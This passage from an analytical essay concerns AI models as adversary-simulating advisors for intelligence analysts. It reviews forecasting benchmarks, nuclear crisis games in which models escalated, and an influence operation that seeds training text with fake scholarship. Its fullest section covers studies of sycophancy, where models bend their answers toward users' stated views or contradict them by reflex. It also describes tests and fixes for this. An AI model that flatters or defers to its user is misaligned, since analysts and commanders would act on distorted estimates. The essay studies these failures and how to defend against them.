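About 98% of the votes in the dataset were in favour, so a model that always voted yes would be right about 98% of the time while missing every vote against and every abstention. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for votes in favour, votes against and abstentions. Always voting yes scores 33% on this measure. GPT-4o scored 67.5% on votes from before its training data ended, in October 2023, and 52.8% on later ones.

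GPT-4o did better than a simple rule, but apparently less well when it could not have read about the result. The size of the drop is uncertain because the dataset contains only 16 votes against, and these determine a third of the score. A handful of votes could therefore account for much of the difference. Raw accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 90.7%.

GPT-4o also did worse on drafts from Western countries (53.7%) than on others (69.0%). Russia and China declined to support drafts sponsored by the United States, Britain and France more often than any others. If the pattern holds for newer models, they will be least reliable at predicting how a rival will respond to a Western proposal, which is what a Western analyst most needs to know.

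On the same benchmark, models that wrote fluently did not always show good judgment. Liang and colleagues also had models write the speeches that countries gave after voting and predict whether drafts would pass. Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, wrote speeches as close in meaning to the real ones as any model did. But it scored only 57.8% at predicting whether a draft would pass, compared with 82.3% for GPT-4o and 50% for guessing.

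*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) also tests its European Parliament simulation against real votes, and reports a weighted F1 score of 0.793. F1 accounts for both missed votes and false predictions, and a perfect score is 1. Members of the parliament mostly follow their national parties, which makes them easier to predict than a leader who is accountable to no one.

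| Test | Answers compared with | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear benchmark, Jensen and colleagues | Other models, countries and runs | Behaviour only |
| Prompt language, Touchent | The same model in another language | Behaviour only |
| Student exercises, Solopova and colleagues | Students' choices | Likeness to students |
| Nuclear crisis games, Payne | The opponent's next move | Accuracy about other AI models |
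| Security Council votes, Liang and colleagues | Recorded votes | Accuracy about governments' public positions |

Both tests against recorded votes concern public acts, which governments often signal in advance, whereas a government works hard to hide a decision to launch a surprise attack.

### Do past patterns hide unusual moves?

Srivatsan thinks the main danger is how AI systems rank an enemy's possible moves. The systems can generate unusual moves, but few commanders will see them. By this account, planners first build in assumptions, for example that past behaviour predicts future intent. The system learns from historical data that fits those assumptions, so it gives low confidence to any move without a precedent. Software designed to save a commander's time then shows only the top of the list. Commanders short of time accept what matches their doctrine, and the reports they write afterwards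 become data for the next round.

In Srivatsan's main example, Iran's record from 2015 to 2024 suggested that it would act through allied militias and avoid strangling the Gulf's economy, but in 2026 it closed the Strait of Hormuz and fired missiles at infrastructure in the Gulf states. In a hypothetical case, an Indian system trained on data from 25 years of nuclear restraint puts the probability that Pakistan will use a tactical nuclear weapon below 1%, and planners leave the scenario in an annex.

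One of Payne's games fits this account closely. For 18 turns, GPT-5.2 had made threats and then acted with restraint. With the deadline approaching, Gemini cited this pattern and predicted an all-out conventional mobilisation. GPT-5.2 instead chose a nuclear campaign, which one of the game's random accidents then escalated to all-out nuclear war. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's habit of making empty threats might hide a real strike, but still forecast only a threat. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning, which another accident turned into a war, so the forecast was more accurate than the outcome suggests. The models had learned these patterns during the game rather than from decades of doctrine, but they made the mistake Srivatsan describes. Human analysts made the same mistake in October 1973, when they relied on Egypt's record of autumn exercises.

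The Iranian case is weaker. Srivatsan supports the claim about the annexes with a commentary from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, and cites no output from any military system. American planners had also spent decades preparing for Iran to close the strait. A system that faithfully learned their doctrine should have treated a closure as a serious possibility, so if officials ignored it, doctrine was probably not the reason. Claude's memo for Alex de Waal did warn of a closure, though de Waal requested the memo after the war had begun. Learning from old text evidently does not stop a model from mentioning such a move when asked about risks.

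A low probability may also be correct. Most unprecedented moves never happen, and a system that ranked them all highly would be useless. The problem is sorting by probability alone. Suppose a system gives limited retaliation an 80% chance and the closure of a strait a 5% chance, and that retaliation would do 2 units of damage and the closure 100. Sorting by probability puts retaliation first, but sorting the same estimates by probability times damage puts the closure first, with 5 units against 1.6.

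This remedy fails if the estimate is far too low. At 0.1%, the closure would count for only 0.1 units and would drop down the list again. An AI red team could help by explaining why the adversary might now act differently than it has before, for example because it expects to lose power if it waits. The explanation would give analysts a reason to reconsider the 0.1%, if the red team had the adversary's motives right.

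### Text that the adversary wrote

An adversary can influence what a model learns about it. In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt describes a Russia-linked operation that used ChatGPT to create a credible-looking research institute. The institute had papers, an index and a list of real experts who had never agreed to be listed. Few people saw its posts, but developers collect training text in bulk, so even little-read pages can end up in it.

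Brandt's account does not show that any model learned from the fake institute. But governments have a motive for such deception. Egypt, for example, gained from misleading foreign analysts about its air force before the 1973 war. A government planning a similar surprise today could publish hundreds of articles, apparently by independent scholars, about its weakness and its fear of war. An AI red team that had learned from them would play a timid adversary. Analysts using it might then treat its portrayal as independent confirmation of the articles, even though the same government was the source of both.

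Forgery may not even be necessary, because in some countries official statements and a controlled press already make up much of what people can publish. A virtual leader that reasons in the real leader's language might therefore pick up more of the propaganda along with more of the culture. Secret intelligence would help correct this, but an adversary can plant false reports there too.

### How to score the adversary's case

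A tester can check how accurately a model represents an adversary by comparing the model's choices with what the adversary later does. The tester writes questions with clear answers and a deadline, such as whether a government will mobilise its reserves by the end of March. The model must have finished training before the answers existed, and it must not be able to search for them. It then plays the adversary's leader and chooses what to do. Since a single run can be a fluke, the tester repeats each question many times and records how often the model makes each choice.

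If a virtual Sadat attacks in 30 of 100 runs, that does not necessarily mean the chance of war is 30%. Testers have to check over many questions whether such frequencies are well calibrated before treating them as probabilities. If they are, testers can use the Brier score to evaluate the role-play as they would ordinary forecasts.

The score also needs a baseline for comparison. Suppose that adversaries attack in 10 of 100 crises. A forecaster who says 10% every time gets an average Brier score of 0.09 without knowing anything about the individual crises. A virtual leader that attacks in 40% of runs for the ten crises where the real adversary attacked, and in 10% of runs for the rest, scores 0.045, which is half the error. One that never attacks is right 90 times out of 100 but scores 0.10, slightly worse than the forecaster.

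Past crises offer many more cases. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, compares the actions of eight models with a database of how governments behaved in territorial disputes involving superpowers from 1945 to 2015. This kind of comparison can reveal that models threaten too much or concede too little overall, but it cannot show that a model represents a particular leader accurately. A model that correctly predicted a leader's break from the pattern would score worse for it.

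A model can also predict a decision correctly for the wrong reasons. For example, it could predict that Egypt would attack because Sadat expected to destroy Israel's army. The prediction would be correct, but analysts who believed the reason would misread the war. To test a model's reasons, researchers can list the goals, beliefs and constraints that the leader's own papers reveal, then count how many the model named and how many of its claims the papers contradict. They could run such a test with the Hamas minutes that Israeli forces captured. A model that finished training before the minutes became public could play Hamas's leaders, and judges could compare its reasons with the recorded ones.

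A past crisis is a fair test only if the answer was not in the model's training data. Every current model has been trained on accounts of how the 1973 war began and what historians say about Sadat's motives, and changing the names would hardly disguise the story. Researchers would need government papers released after the model was trained, or a model trained only on text from before the crisis. The papers can also mislead, since leaders sometimes write for posterity and may leave out their least flattering motives.

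Some governments will never open their archives, and Pozniak and Sania point out that leaders misrepresent their preferences on purpose. They suggest evaluating smaller tasks, such as mapping the interests and constraints of everyone involved. Experts can check the map for omissions, sources and honest marking of uncertainty. This check could happen before a crisis ended and would catch a virtual Sadat that left out the diplomatic stalemate, but experts who shared the analysts' assumptions might not notice what was missing.

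Whichever method researchers choose, they should also ask the same model directly, without giving it a role, what Egypt will do. In the Security Council test, the model always voted as the country's representative, so its scores cannot show whether playing the part helped. If the direct question gives equally accurate answers, analysts have no reason to trust the virtual leader's predictions more than the model's own estimate. They might still use the role-play to find motives they had not considered and check those against other evidence.

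## When to ask for the adversary's case, and how to build and test the advisor

Hearing the adversary's case can correct a mistaken judgment, but it can also lead analysts to abandon a correct one, and it takes time to read. Whether to ask for it depends on how likely each outcome is and how much it would matter.

### When a challenge pays

Suppose a manager is deciding whether an AI advisor should challenge the consensus view. Let *p* be the chance that the view is wrong, *d* the chance that the challenge then corrects it, and *L* the loss that the correction avoids. The expected gain is *p*·*d*·*L*. The view is right with probability 1 − *p*. In that case the challenge has a chance *f* of overturning it anyway, which causes a loss *M*. There is also a running cost *c*, mostly the time people spend preparing and reading the challenge. It is worth making when

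*p*·*d*·*L* > (1 − *p*)·*f*·*M* + *c*.

With invented figures of *p* = 0.1, *d* = 0.2, *L* = 100, *f* = 0.05, *M* = 20 and *c* = 0.5, the gain is 2.0 and the drawbacks total 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, so the challenge is worthwhile. If *f* doubles, as it might with an advisor that argues more fluently but no more accurately, the drawbacks rise to 2.3 and the challenge is no longer worthwhile.

Solving for *p* gives the manager a simpler question:

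*p* > (*f*·*M* + *c*) / (*d*·*L* + *f*·*M*).

With the original figures, the challenge is worthwhile if the chance that the consensus is wrong exceeds about 7%. Doubling *f* raises the threshold to about 11%.

Nobody will know these quantities precisely. A group's record on similar judgments gives a rough estimate of *p*. Trials on problems with known answers could provide estimates of *d* and *f*, but only if some groups start with the right answer. In hidden-profile experiments, most groups start with a wrong or divided preference, so the results provide little evidence about *f*.

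#### Why not challenge everything?

An AI advisor could challenge every draft, but readers would probably come to expect objections and pay less attention, so *d* would fall. With the original figures, *d* has to stay above 14% for the challenge to be worthwhile. Inattentive readers are also harder to talk out of a correct view, so *f* will fall too, but the running cost *c* may not fall as far. If *d* and *f* both drop to a quarter of their original values and *c* stays the same, the gain is 0.5 and the cost is 0.7.

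General Wilson's 1975 plan reserved the devil's advocate for papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or dangerous if wrong. Importance and danger both raise *L*, and controversy suggests a high *p*. The plan had no condition for the harm a challenge might do, although in his memo Wilson reported fears that the system's "(non-monetary) costs might outweigh its benefits" (quoted in Marchio, 2023, *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973*).

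Wilson required only one of the three conditions, so a controversial paper on a trivial subject would have qualified. If *p* is 0.3 but *L* is only 5 and *M* only 1, the gain is 0.3 and the cost is more than 0.5. A 1977 CIA monograph, which Marchio also describes, came closer to the formula. It advised using the technique on important subjects that also involved substantial uncertainty and debate.

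Debate is an unreliable guide to *p*, however, because people who share a mistaken assumption have no reason to debate it. In October 1973, a better clue was that analysts needed a separate innocent explanation for each of the Egyptian manoeuvres, the Syrian build-up and the Soviet evacuation. The advisor could provide another clue. If it puts the chance of war at 25% without having seen the draft, and the draft implies 5%, the manager has a reason to ask for the adversary's case.

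### Keeping the user's opinion out of the question

An estimate can serve as a check only if the model isn't repeating its user's view. The simplest precaution is to withhold that view from the model. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, measured how much the wording of a message affects sycophancy.

They began with 40 yes-or-no questions on which reasonable people disagree, about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and worded each in 11 ways. One was a plain question, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. The other ten were statements, beliefs ("I believe that...") and convictions ("I am convinced that..."), for and against the claim. Some of the beliefs and convictions were in the first person, and others were attributed to "the user". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all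 440 prompts ten times each, and two AI graders scored the answers for traits such as flattery and excessive agreement.

Answers to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, and answers to the other forms scored higher by a reported 24 percentage points. Among those other forms, convictions produced the most sycophancy and plain statements the least. "I believe" produced more than "the user believes". Part of the gap is unsurprising, because a neutral question contains no opinion to agree with.

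The second experiment is more useful to a designer. Here every prompt stated a view, and the researchers compared ways of handling it:

| What happened to the user's statement | Sycophancy (model coefficient; lower is better) |
|---|---|
| The model answered it as written | 1.13 |
| The model answered it "without being sycophantic" | 0.51 |
| The model rephrased it as a question, then answered | 0.16 |
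| A separate model rephrased it, and the answering model received the question | −0.55 |

Rephrasing worked better than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and it worked best when a separate model did it. In its summary of the study, the UK AI Security Institute recommends that developers put the rephrasing instruction in the system prompt. Users can also rephrase their own prompts, asking "Will Egypt attack this month?" instead of writing that they are convinced it won't.

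The experiments used single AI-written messages on subjects without a clear right answer. One grader consistently gave higher scores than the other. Dubois and colleagues did not test whether the rephrased questions got more accurate answers.

#### Why instructions are not enough

A model that has seen the user's opinion has trouble ignoring it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave two older models 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates over cleaning. Each prompt contained both sides' accounts in full, and the versions of a dispute differed only in which side was labelled as the user's. Both models tended to favour whichever side the user claimed. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 not to be biased in the user's favour, it became biased against the user.

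They then showed each model an answer from a fresh copy that did not know which side the user was on. This reduced the bias far more than any instruction did, but some remained. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Designers should therefore show the user the uninformed copy's answer directly, instead of passing it through a model that knows what the user wants.

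Sometimes the opinion can't be hidden, for example when an analyst wants comments on a draft. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) tested a remedy for this on six models. Before answering, the model considers how it would respond if the user had suggested the opposite, and if the user had suggested nothing. On debate questions, this brought sycophancy close to zero for most models. The plain instruction "Do not be sycophantic" was less reliable. It made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic and made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagree too readily. Haiku still disagreed too readily with the better remedy.

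Requests for a document need more care than requests for an opinion. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures how far the belief expressed in a model's answer moves with the user's apparent belief. A score of 0 means it does not move, and 100 means it moves as far as the user's. In August 2026 the leading models of eight developers scored between 1 and 28 in conversation, but between 17 and 70 when users set them a task that took a doubtful claim for granted. Claude Fable 5 rose from 1 to 19. An officer who asks for a briefing on why the border is quiet is therefore more likely to get agreement than one who asks whether it is quiet, so officers should ask for the estimate before they ask for any drafting.

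#### The price of a stubborn model

Developers could instead train or instruct a model to resist its users, but it may then resist good evidence as well. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026), users suggested answers that conflicted with the model's own. Half the suggestions were right. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the suggestions came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus adopted 27% and Sonnet 98%. Opus was better at resisting unsupported opinions but worse at accepting good information. Instructions to resist the user also made the models less responsive to trustworthy sources.

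*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports a more extreme case in older models that researchers had fine-tuned on examples of resisting users. When a user hesitantly offered the right answer to a question the model had got wrong, these models accepted it only 27–47% of the time. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) describes the same trade-off for several other methods and concludes that developers should aim for selective models, which resist unsupported pressure but still respond to evidence.

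Withholding the user's leaning from the model largely avoids this trade-off, because it removes the pressure to agree without making the model less likely to change its answer. Telling the model that the user will never see its answer is no substitute, since when Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tried this, the user's false belief influenced the models about as much as before.

### The order of work

The advisor should give its own estimate before anyone asks for the adversary's case. Models respond to claims in the conversation no matter who makes them, so a long speech in Sadat's voice could raise the estimate without adding any evidence. If the adversary's case reveals something the advisor had overlooked, the advisor can revise its estimate, as long as it keeps the first figure visible and explains the change.

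Users should also write down their own views before consulting an AI, as TechTarget's *AI sycophancy*, a guide for executives, recommends. If they keep that record out of the prompt, they can later check whether the advice changed their minds.

A separate instance of the model should then argue the adversary's case. It has no earlier estimate to stay consistent with, and the designer can control what information it receives. An instance playing Sadat, for example, should not receive the American judgment that Egypt could not hold ground in Sinai, unless there is evidence that Sadat shared it. Both instances have the same training, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. A model from another developer may help, though it will have been trained on much of the same text.

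The advisor should label each output as an estimate or an assigned case within the paragraph itself, not just in a heading, so that an aide who copies the text also copies the label.

Finally, the advisor should list observable signs that would tell the hypotheses apart, such as whether a field hospital has moved, so that a commander has something to check. In 1982, a panel of senior reviewers who advised American intelligence on its estimates recommended trying devil's advocacy on one or two subjects. According to Marchio, they wanted the trial to produce something similar, "sets of early indicators". Writing the signs down in advance also makes it harder to keep waiting for one more, as the CIA's military analysts did in 1973.

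### An invented border build-up

Morvia, a fictional country, has moved 40,000 troops to its border with Kestria for an annual exercise. Kestria's analysts think the exercise is routine, and so does the officer consulting the advisor. The officer gives the advisor the raw reports, but not the analysts' draft, and asks, "What is the probability that Morvian troops will cross the border in the next 30 days, for any purpose?"

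The advisor begins with its own estimate:

> My own estimate is 15%, or "very unlikely". Morvia has held this exercise for nine years without attacking, and a war would damage its currency. But this year's exercise will last five weeks instead of two, and engineers have brought bridging equipment for the first time. The reports do not show how much ammunition the troops have.

A second instance, which has received only what Morvia's government is likely to know, then argues the other side:

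> Adversary's case, as Morvia's president might see it; not an estimate. Kestria's new dam will open in spring and control the water for our southern farms. Two years of talks have achieved nothing. Kestria's new air defences arrive this autumn, so our threats lose force every month. We do not need to defeat Kestria's army. If we hold the dam for ten days, the great powers will make both sides negotiate. [Guess: no report shows that the president expects outside powers to step in so quickly.]

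The first instance then lists signs to watch for over the next ten days:

| Sign | Chance if an attack is coming | Chance if it is not | New estimate if this sign appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood supplies reach field hospitals near the border | 60% | 10% | 51% |
| Reservists stay past their release date | 80% | 20% | 41% |
| More tanks arrive | 90% | 75% | 17% |
| Bridging units return to their depots | 10% | 70% | 2% |

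Each new estimate starts from 15% and accounts for only one sign. More tanks would look alarming but would barely change the officer's estimate, because they are nearly as likely in a large exercise.

The advisor agrees with the officer that an attack is unlikely. Kestria should still call up its reserves if its costs match those in the earlier example, where doing so made sense above a 5% chance of attack. The adversary's case adds the dam as a possible target. Analysts who ask only whether Morvia could win a war might leave it lightly guarded, but an officer who has read the president's reasoning can protect it without concluding that an attack is likely.

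### The opposite-leanings test

To find out whether an advisor bends towards its user, a tester can submit the same evidence twice and change only the stated leaning. In one version the officer is 90% sure that Morvia will attack. In the other, the officer thinks there is only a 10% chance. Suppose the advisor answers 30% to the first and 15% to the second. The tester can compare how far the advisor moved with how far the user did:

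(logit 0.30 − logit 0.15) / (logit 0.90 − logit 0.10) = 0.89 / 4.39 ≈ 0.20,

where logit *q* = ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), the logarithm of the odds. The advisor moved about a fifth as far as its user. This is a two-prompt version of the Pander Score, which Botas and colleagues calculate from up to 32 prompts for each claim, and it would count as a score of 20. Log-odds give more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. That suits warning of an attack, where a shift from 4% to 8% can change a decision and a shift from 50% to 54% rarely does.

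A low score is not enough, because an advisor that ignores everything would score 0. The tester also needs two versions with no leaning, one of which adds strong new evidence. In the next table, four invented advisors all start with an estimate of 10%. The new report is five times as likely if an attack is coming as if one is not, so it should raise the estimate to about 36%.

| Advisor | User doubts an attack | User expects an attack | No leaning, new report |
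|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 4% | 30% | 36% |
| Contrarian | 25% | 4% | 36% |
| Rigid | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| Sound | 10% | 11% | 35% |

An officer's opinion can be evidence, since the officer may know things not in the files. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates this effect from sycophancy by attributing the same opinion to the user in one version and to a third person in another. With GPT-4o mini, a small older model, the shift toward the opinion was about four-fifths as large when it came from a third person as when it came from the user. With Mistral 7B, it was less than half as large. A tester can add a third-person version, and can state in every prompt that the officer has seen only the attached reports.

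Small details of a prompt can also change the answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier work in which formatting changes that left the meaning intact shifted models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The tester should therefore use several wordings of each version and run each one many times. Replies should be as long as they would be in real use, because *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that how much a model is allowed to write affects whether it gives in or corrects itself when challenged. The test should also include tasks such as drafting a briefing, where Botas and colleagues found the most deference.

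Testers should look at individual cases as well as the average. An advisor that scores 20 on one question and −20 on another averages 0 but misleads both users. A single test also doesn't cover every kind of sycophancy. *PARROT* (2025) describes four tests, including ones for taking sides in a dispute and going along with delusions. Models' scores on these tests were only weakly correlated.

The tester can repeat the procedure on the adversary's case. If the advisor's version of Morvia's president becomes timid whenever the officer doubts an attack, the advisor's red-teaming is sycophantic too. To find out whether the advisor is right about Morvia, which these tests don't measure, the tester has to score its forecasts against what happens.

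### Signs of failure in use

An advisor can pass these tests and still be useless in an office. One sign is that it raises token objections that fit any plan, such as "the enemy may react unexpectedly". A manager can check for these by removing the names from an objection and asking a colleague which of several plans it addresses. If the colleague can't tell, the objection is probably too vague to act on.

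Reflexive contradiction is easier to miss because it looks like independent judgment. The advisor's own estimate, unlike a case it is assigned to argue, should often agree with the consensus. If that estimate differs from the draft in the same direction week after week, and later events keep supporting the draft, the advisor is probably contradicting by reflex.

A third sign is that challenges never change anything. With the original figures, 6.5% of challenges overturn the consensus, with 2% correcting a wrong view and 4.5% overturning a right one. An office would have a 26% chance of seeing no change in 20 challenges, so that result proves little. The chance of seeing none in 50 is only about 3%, and at that point the manager should suspect that nobody is reading the challenges. A log should also record smaller effects, such as a change in confidence or a new request for information, since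 human devil's advocates often achieve no more than that.

More changes are not necessarily better. At those rates, more than two-thirds of the overturned judgments would have been right to begin with, even though the challenges are worthwhile overall. A manager who counted only these mistakes might switch the advisor off. Counting only the changes might instead lead the manager to want a more persuasive advisor, which could raise *f* until the challenges were no longer worthwhile.

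The log should include every run, not just the ones that reached a briefing. A user who dislikes the first version of the adversary's case can keep asking for new ones until the adversary seems as weak or aggressive as the user wants, and a reader who sees only the last version cannot know that there were others.
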